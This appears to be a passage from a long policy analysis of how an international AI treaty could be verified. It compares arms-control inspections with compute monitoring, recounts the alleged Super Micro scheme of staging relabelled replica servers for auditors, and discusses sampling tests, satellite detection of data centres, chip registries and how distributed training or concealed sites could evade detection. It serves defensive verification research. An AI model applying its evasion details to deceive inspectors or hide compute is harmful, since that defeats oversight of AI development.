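A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that country. The suspected state may get only 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It cannot refuse them, but it can negotiate over the boundaries of the site and hold them outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive. The Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The treaty therefore provides a power that the IAEA's routine inspectors lacked in Iraq, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria.

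A government that demands a challenge inspection has to accuse another in public, may have to reveal how it got its information, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. In their comparison *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has the backing of a great power. For AI, they propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, which will be difficult without data on false alarms.

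A proven violation may bring little penalty. Wasil (2024) points out in the Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW could suspend Syria's privileges but relied on the UN Security Council for anything tougher. Russia, which has a veto there, backed Syria. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Wasil notes that no official OPCW investigation followed. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW analysed samples from the front and found CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans in warfare, but it had no mandate to say who had used it.

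Wasil also writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW", but the seat was on the Executive Council, and Russia is still a member of the organisation. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* in November 2025, the UK government complained that Russia was standing for the Council again. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness, since the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes.

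The rest of the Uppsala comparison, on who should inspect, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors are eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, organised like the OPCW, that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

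These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, which is weak evidence of what works. The challenge inspection, for example, is in a treaty too. Staffing is a more practical concern, because inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years.

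### Living stocks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Lawfare article, describes a system of national commitments, voluntary information-sharing and consultation. The United States rejected one proposal for verification because of concerns about companies' proprietary information. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until defectors exposed it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no outside inspector had the right to check.

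Even with inspectors, counting bacterial stocks would be of little use. Suppose a laboratory destroys all but one milligram of a bacterial culture. If the bacteria divide once an hour and have enough food, twenty divisions multiply them about a million times, so the laboratory has a kilogram again within a day. A material balance works for plutonium because nobody can grow a small stolen amount into a larger one. For bacteria, a verifier would have to show that nobody in the country had kept even one vial.

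Many laboratories also have good reasons to keep such a vial. Vaccine makers grow dangerous organisms in the same kind of fermenters that a weapons programme would use, and some, including anthrax, occur naturally in soil. Anthrax in a vaccine laboratory is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme, whereas sarin in a bomb crater is hard to explain innocently.

AI chips resemble chemical weapons in that they do not multiply, so an inspector could count a declared stock, watch the owner crush it and record it as destroyed. But a chip's purpose is harder to establish than sarin's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chlorine is a better comparison. Waterworks use it every day, and the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as a weapon only when someone holds it for a prohibited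 purpose, which no laboratory test can establish. Chips also leave no residue. If Syria had been hiding chips, inspectors would have had no suspicious samples to confront it with and would have relied on documents and witnesses from the start.

Model weights are more like biological weapons than chemical ones. Watching a company delete a file does not show that it has no other copies. Copying weights is even easier than growing bacteria, because a culture can die or mutate and someone has to carry it, while a file can be sent over a network unchanged. But bacteria need only food and warmth, while a large model's weights are useless until someone loads them onto chips. A verifier who cannot count the copies can still look for the hardware that runs them, although running one copy takes little hardware.

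## Replica servers staged for inspectors

An inspector who counts servers has to tell real ones from replicas. American prosecutors allege that in 2025 smugglers put thousands of replica AI servers in warehouses in Southeast Asia, where auditors expected to find real ones that had already gone to China. One of the accused has since pleaded guilty and another is awaiting trial.

### The Super Micro case

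On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, consists entirely of allegations.

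Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not put a figure on the rest, though they say that most of what Company-1 ordered through the defendants ended up there.

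Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips. At the rate Parshall calculated for H100s, those chips and their cooling would draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Company-1 had nowhere to run them, and Super Micro's own compliance staff grew suspicious. The staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

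The defendants allegedly staged non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers at a rented warehouse in August 2025 for company auditors who wanted to see the servers themselves. That December they prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which enforces the export controls. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker as they unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report.

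Smugglers had used this trick before. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. The investigation found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. He made a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still a fugitive. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, told reporters in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was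 just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026). In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Epoch AI thinks that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies. Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, but the hold applied only to orders in Megaspeed's name. Prosecutors allege that Liaw got around it by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026).

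### Testing the server instead of the label

An inspector who counts servers by sight relies on labels to identify them. If a sticker carries a genuine serial number, it will match the sales list whatever is inside the case. The case is mostly sheet metal, which a workshop can copy. Presenting the replicas as boxed stock makes them harder to detect, because real servers in storage are also switched off and use no electricity.

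A nuclear inspector with a gamma-ray detector would notice if a thief had replaced the uranium in a labelled cylinder with sand. An IAEA seal would also be harder to move than Super Micro's stickers were. But stronger stickers would help an inspector of AI servers only a little, because a smuggler could take out the chips and leave the labelled case in the warehouse.

The defendants allegedly reused the replicas in December, which suggests that the August audit had not exposed them. It is hard to know how much the visual count explains this, because a "friendly" auditor might have ignored even an unconvincing replica.

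To test the server itself, an inspector has to plug it in and make it compute. The inspector could, for example, have each chip multiply two tables of random numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns. This takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion a second at the precision commonly used for AI, so it should finish in roughly a hundredth of a second. A good gaming card would take several times as long, and an empty case could not do the calculation at all. The inspector should choose the numbers on the spot, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and unplug the network cable, so that a computer elsewhere cannot supply it.

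A speed test shows that the server contains working AI chips, but they may not be the chips that Super Micro sold. A smuggler could borrow real servers for the day. The inspector can rule this out with hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a fresh random number with a secret key stored inside it and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The Nvidia chips in the indictment, the H100, H200 and B200, all contain such a key, and relabeling another machine does not transfer the key to it.

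A server with eight H100s can draw several times what a normal wall socket supplies, and few warehouses have cables ready for it. If the inspector needs half an hour to unpack, connect and test each server, 3,000 servers would take 1,500 hours, so an inspector who visits will have to test a sample. Remote checks may be cheaper. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview about research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in the center's simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than remote location checks did.

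### How many servers to test

The chance that a random sample exposes at least one fake is

P = 1 − (1 − fq)^n

where f is the share of servers that are fake, q is the chance that a check exposes a fake, and n is the number of servers checked. To catch the smuggler on any one check, the inspector has to pick a fake and also recognise it, which happens with probability f × q. The probability that all n checks find nothing is (1 − fq)^n, and P is the remainder.

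Suppose 10% of the servers in a warehouse are fake and the inspector checks 45. If the inspector switches each one on, so that no fake can pass (q = 1), the chance of finding at least one fake is about 99%. The formula for cans of plutonium also gives a sample size of 45 when 100 of 1,000 items are bad and the chance of missing them all is set at 1%.

If the inspector checks only the labels, and replicas are good enough that this check detects one only 2% of the time (q = 0.02), the chance of finding a fake among 45 servers falls to about 9%. The inspector would have to check about 2,300 servers to get back to 99%.

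Even that is optimistic about visual checks, because the formula assumes that each one is an independent chance of detection. Replicas from the same workshop share the same flaws, so an inspector who cannot see the flaw in the first will probably not see it in the next 2,000. Checking more of them therefore adds very little, and a better test would help much more.

A few power-on tests would have been enough to expose the alleged scheme. If half the servers in a warehouse are fake, testing seven at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one fake, and if all of them are fake, the first test will find one.

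### Megaspeed and the missing boxes

The formula also requires inspectors to choose at random from all the servers, which the owner of the building can prevent. Nvidia ran into this problem at Megaspeed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. He said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at "some of the boxes", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). If all the fakes are among the boxes that inspectors cannot open, f is zero for the rest, and even a perfect test of all the rest will find no fakes.

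A count can still reveal a shortfall. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers at its sites equivalent to about 86,000. In a nuclear material balance, the difference of about 50,000 chips would be recorded as unaccounted for, and measurement error cannot explain it. But the missing chips could be held legally elsewhere, or the import figures and the count could cover different dates. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

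At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied lying and testified that he had believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Five days later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment that mentions Megaspeed. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

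Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Huang said Nvidia had developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips after they are sold.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) predicted that they would be able to move thousands to tens of thousands a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that they moved about 140,000 in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

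CNAS modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server builders, and send some on to China. The model repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and records the range of totals. As a rough comparison, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers this data patchy and probably unreliable.

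Epoch AI's more recent estimate is larger, at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing capacity in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted them for errors and scaled them up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000. The inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges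 gives anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million.

The first method depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and there is no good way to measure it. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Feldgoise points out that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. If investigators detected 300,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 600,000 with 50% hidden and 3 million with 90% hidden.

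Two companies also account for most of the alleged total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, leaving some 30,000 from all other cases. If the Super Micro allegations proved false, half of the documented total would disappear. About another two-fifths would disappear if Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a data centre in Malaysia. New cases could also raise the total. Constantin reports that prosecutors charged a California man in early October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

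Epoch AI's estimate broadly agrees with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, which put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers. CNAS attributes some of the uncertainty to underfunded enforcement. It calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the budget for enforcing all US export controls is $55 million a year.

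### Routes through public records

Public documents show some of the routes, but mostly for small shipments. For Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, from companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together these were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought from Super Micro.

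Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name. Relabelled shipments will not appear in such a search, and CNAS cites news reports in which Chinese chip sellers described labelling shipments as tea or toys. The report's largest finding is about Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS traced its ownership through a network of people who may have ties to China.

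Comparing two countries' records can reveal more than searching either one. The IAEA makes the same kind of comparison when it matches one plant's shipments with another plant's receipts. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the $3.2 billion gap may be innocent, since customs offices can disagree about the origin of goods that pass through a third country. But Chinese law does not forbid the sale of the chips in these servers, so importers in China have less reason to disguise them than exporters in Malaysia do.

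## Finding undeclared data centres

To run smuggled chips, the new owner has to bring them together, power them and cool them, which gives investigators a building to look for. Searching for such buildings tests whether declarations of data centres are complete, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that successful verification depends on it.

### Signs outside the building

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a combination of three features distinguishes these sites from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, which look like boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators; and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

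Cooling units reveal the most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers count the units, measure the fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate how much power the computers can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, as given in a permit, implies about 212 megawatts. The researchers expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled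 condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an entry on a cloud company's site in Virginia, uses these smears to infer that one building is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* also cites cars parked at the entrances. Some satellites measure heat directly. SatVu, which sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they show when a site starts up, though this is a sales claim rather than a test result.

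Permit applications and company announcements can also reveal a data centre. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity, the address, the owner and a plan of the site. Contractors and grid operators sometimes announce their part in a project. These sources can be out of date or wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, where company announcements did not match what satellites recorded.

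Epoch AI's searches usually start with a tip. Its researchers learned from news reports that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then scanned images of the county for cleared land and for buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres near a Meta site in Ohio. Scanning a whole country for a data centre whose owner has announced nothing is much harder than scanning one county where a company is known to have a site.

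### Four sizes of data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well these signs work for data centres ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. They assume roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the largest size draws about 100 megawatts. The CoreWeave site in Virginia is close to this, with an estimated 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 megawatts. They judge that a site of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible to conceal.

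A data centre's 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but need a lot of cooling for a building that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually serve much larger premises. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above. Electricity use is less distinctive because smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts.

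A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about a megawatt, and its owner can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Buildings with central chillers account for 19% of commercial floor space in the United States, so an analyst who saw chillers in an image would have no particular reason to suspect a data centre.

Even the air conditioning would not distinguish a data centre drawing 100 kilowatts, since 43% of American commercial buildings have units of the same kind. Koopmanschap and Barten write that millions of electricity customers draw a comparable load. That is hard to reconcile with Parshall's count of 943,000 commercial buildings averaging more than 25 kilowatts, a quarter of the data centre's load. But even a much smaller number would be too many for inspectors to visit.

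Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that picks data centres out of satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). With so few small facilities in the sample, even a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it gives no evidence of where in that range detection begins to fail. They acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that it is impossible below that.

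Even a classifier with a high detection rate will flag some ordinary buildings when it searches a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads in a country with a million commercial buildings. Many of the correct leads would be legitimate data centres, which investigators would have to rule out one by one. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large data centres in 2023. Investigators may also lack a complete list of legitimate sites to start from. Yglesias (2026), in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, could not find a reliable count of the data centres built in the United States in 2025.

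Large sites don't always have visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's researchers note that Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. They expect this design to become less practical as owners pack more power into each building.

The type of chip also affects how much computing capacity an investigator might miss. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The totals in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* give about 0.8 kilowatts for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A site just under 10 megawatts could therefore hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips, or 12,000 of the kind in Abilene. Export controls have left Huawei with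 less efficient chips, so its data centres need more power for the same capacity and are easier to find. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the Horinger campus from satellite images and public documents, without a visit.

### Owners who hide

An owner trying to avoid detection can weaken most of these signals at some cost. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also say it is very uncertain how much concealment can achieve. Combining methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, and investigators need a utility's cooperation to read its records. If the government is the one hiding the site, it will refuse both. Satellites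 need no permission, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend them as a first filter.

Utility records are also becoming less complete for ordinary commercial reasons. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for data centres' own use, almost nine times the total capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue. A site that generates all its own power will not appear in a utility's records, but its power plant leaves other traces. Gas turbines need an air-quality permit in the United States, and Epoch AI's researchers identified the turbines at Abilene in a satellite image.

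### Epoch AI's count as a material balance

Epoch AI's ownership figures for the end of 2025 form a material balance:

20.2 million sold − 15.7 million traced to an owner = 4.5 million left over

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as chips, but *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter, shows that the unit is H100-equivalents. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the number of physical chips left over could be well below 4.5 million.

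Most of the remainder is probably not hidden. Its likely owners include Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments, firms that run their own models, and national laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has a Virginia site on Epoch AI's map, so a chip can be in the remainder even though researchers know where it is. The reverse is more common, since Epoch AI attributes millions of chips to companies such as Google and Microsoft without knowing which buildings they are in.

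Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so H100-equivalents that they expect to stay unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a cluster that size would be about as big as Abilene, the second-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, and 50 times as big as the 20,000-chip cluster in Parshall's example of a very large training run. The balance sets no lower limit, because there may be no hidden cluster at all.

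Even the upper limit assumes that the companies on record still have their chips. The buyer in the Super Micro case would have appeared in sales figures as an ordinary customer, although prosecutors allege that most of the servers it bought went to China. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its main ownership figures and estimates them separately.

The total is uncertain too. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates many of the figures from revenue and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a typical margin of error of a factor of 1.5 either way. If that applied to the whole total, the true figure could be from 13 to 30 million, and the uncertainty would be larger than the 4.5 million left over. The plutonium balance at a large reprocessing plant has the same problem, but for chips, better records could remove most of the error, because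 manufacturers know how many they have made. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips.

The newsletter estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Because chips take roughly three months to go from sale to operation, about 4 million more had been sold but were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A search for heat or power use would not have found them.

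Locations are harder to establish than owners, but Epoch AI has made quick progress. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in identified facilities at 15%. The share was about 27% by July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and 46% by 3 December, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%. Epoch AI's researchers also warn that many sites below 100 megawatts could be missing, and that together these could have a significant amount of computing power.

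Even if a larger share of the world's AI chips has been located, the number without a known location may not have fallen. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world total has only doubled since the end of 2025, which is slower than that rate implies, the 54% still without a known location would come to about 22 million H100-equivalents, compared with 17 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's balance.

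The owner of a data centre is often not the one using its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though it rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. A verifier with a complete map of data centres and their owners would therefore still not know who was training which models.

### Why the size that matters may fall

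An agreement's threshold determines how small a data centre inspectors have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would require licences above a certain computing speed, 10¹⁷ operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10¹⁸ in *Keep the Future Human*. An H100 performs one to two quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, depending on numerical precision, so these limits correspond to about 50 to 100 chips and 500 to 1,000 chips respectively. All three thresholds are far below the 10,000 chips at which satellite detection has worked.

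Better algorithms would lower the thresholds still further, because developers could reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, a training run that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 2,200 in two years and 740 in three. By then it would fit in a building with the same cooling equipment as a hotel. The actual rate is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but that figure covers inference rather than training, and cheaper hardware probably accounts for part of the fall.

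The biggest data centres are becoming easier to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This helps a government that only wants to know who is building the next leading model. But an agreement that prohibits a fixed capability becomes harder to verify over time, because the smallest cluster that could reach that capability keeps shrinking.

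Spreading training over distant sites can also make undeclared data centres harder to find. Chips normally work close together because they have to share their results after every step. If a model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each, sending one full set means moving 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. A step of computation may take only a few seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

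Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo is one such method (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 398*). Models with billions of weights trained this way reached a similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, which would reduce the 160 seconds in the example to an average of less than two. Clark points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI development by monitoring large data centres, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

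According to Ansari, startups had trained models with 10 billion weights this way by April 2026, which shows that the approach works, but at a scale well short of the leading models. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that a Chinese network that opened in December 2025 links 40 cities and achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that figure is right, the network uses tens of thousands of miles of optical fibre, so it is weak evidence of what small hidden clusters could do over the internet.

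A violator could benefit from splitting the work among just a few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. At one kilowatt per chip, such a site would draw about 5 megawatts, a range in which Clymer's sample had no facilities. Four of these sites would be enough for Parshall's run if splitting it caused no loss of efficiency. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would limit connection speeds between unmonitored clusters to make this harder, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains.

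### What intelligence agencies and insiders can add

All these estimates come from researchers who work with commercial images and public documents. Intelligence agencies also have their own satellites, intercepted communications and informants, so they may be able to find sites well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this, and say public information gives little basis for estimating how small a site the agencies could detect. Outsiders also don't know how much the agencies have tried to find out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power.

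The nuclear record partly supports this argument. National agencies have helped the IAEA find secret sites, but Iraq's enrichment programme became known only after the Gulf War, even though it occupied large plants. Some specialised methods also work only once investigators suspect a particular site. Seismic sensors, for example, can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby.

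Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for, which satellite images often cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and notes strong precedents for them. A report becomes more likely as more people know about a site. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 87% if 200 people know and about 10% if ten do. These figures treat each person's decision as independent, which is optimistic in a country that punishes informants and their families.

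Splitting a training run between many sites makes each building harder to detect, but it may increase the number of people involved. If Parshall's 1,250 clusters of 16 chips had two technicians each, 2,500 people would be working on them, though most might not know what their cluster was for. The draft agreement allows owners to leave a cluster of 16 chips unregistered, so an investigator who found one would still have to show that it was part of a larger training run.

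*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, and less on detecting secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten see the two as complementary. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began, to find chips that owners already had.

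## A registry of AI chips

Verifiers need a registry that lists every chip so they can follow each new one from the factory to a monitored building. Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, in which owners would have to report the chips they hold, transfer and retire. The paper argues that a registry works especially well against training spread over many small sites. Splitting the work wastes computing power, so a violator needs more chips in total and has to keep more of them off the registry.

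### The life of an entry

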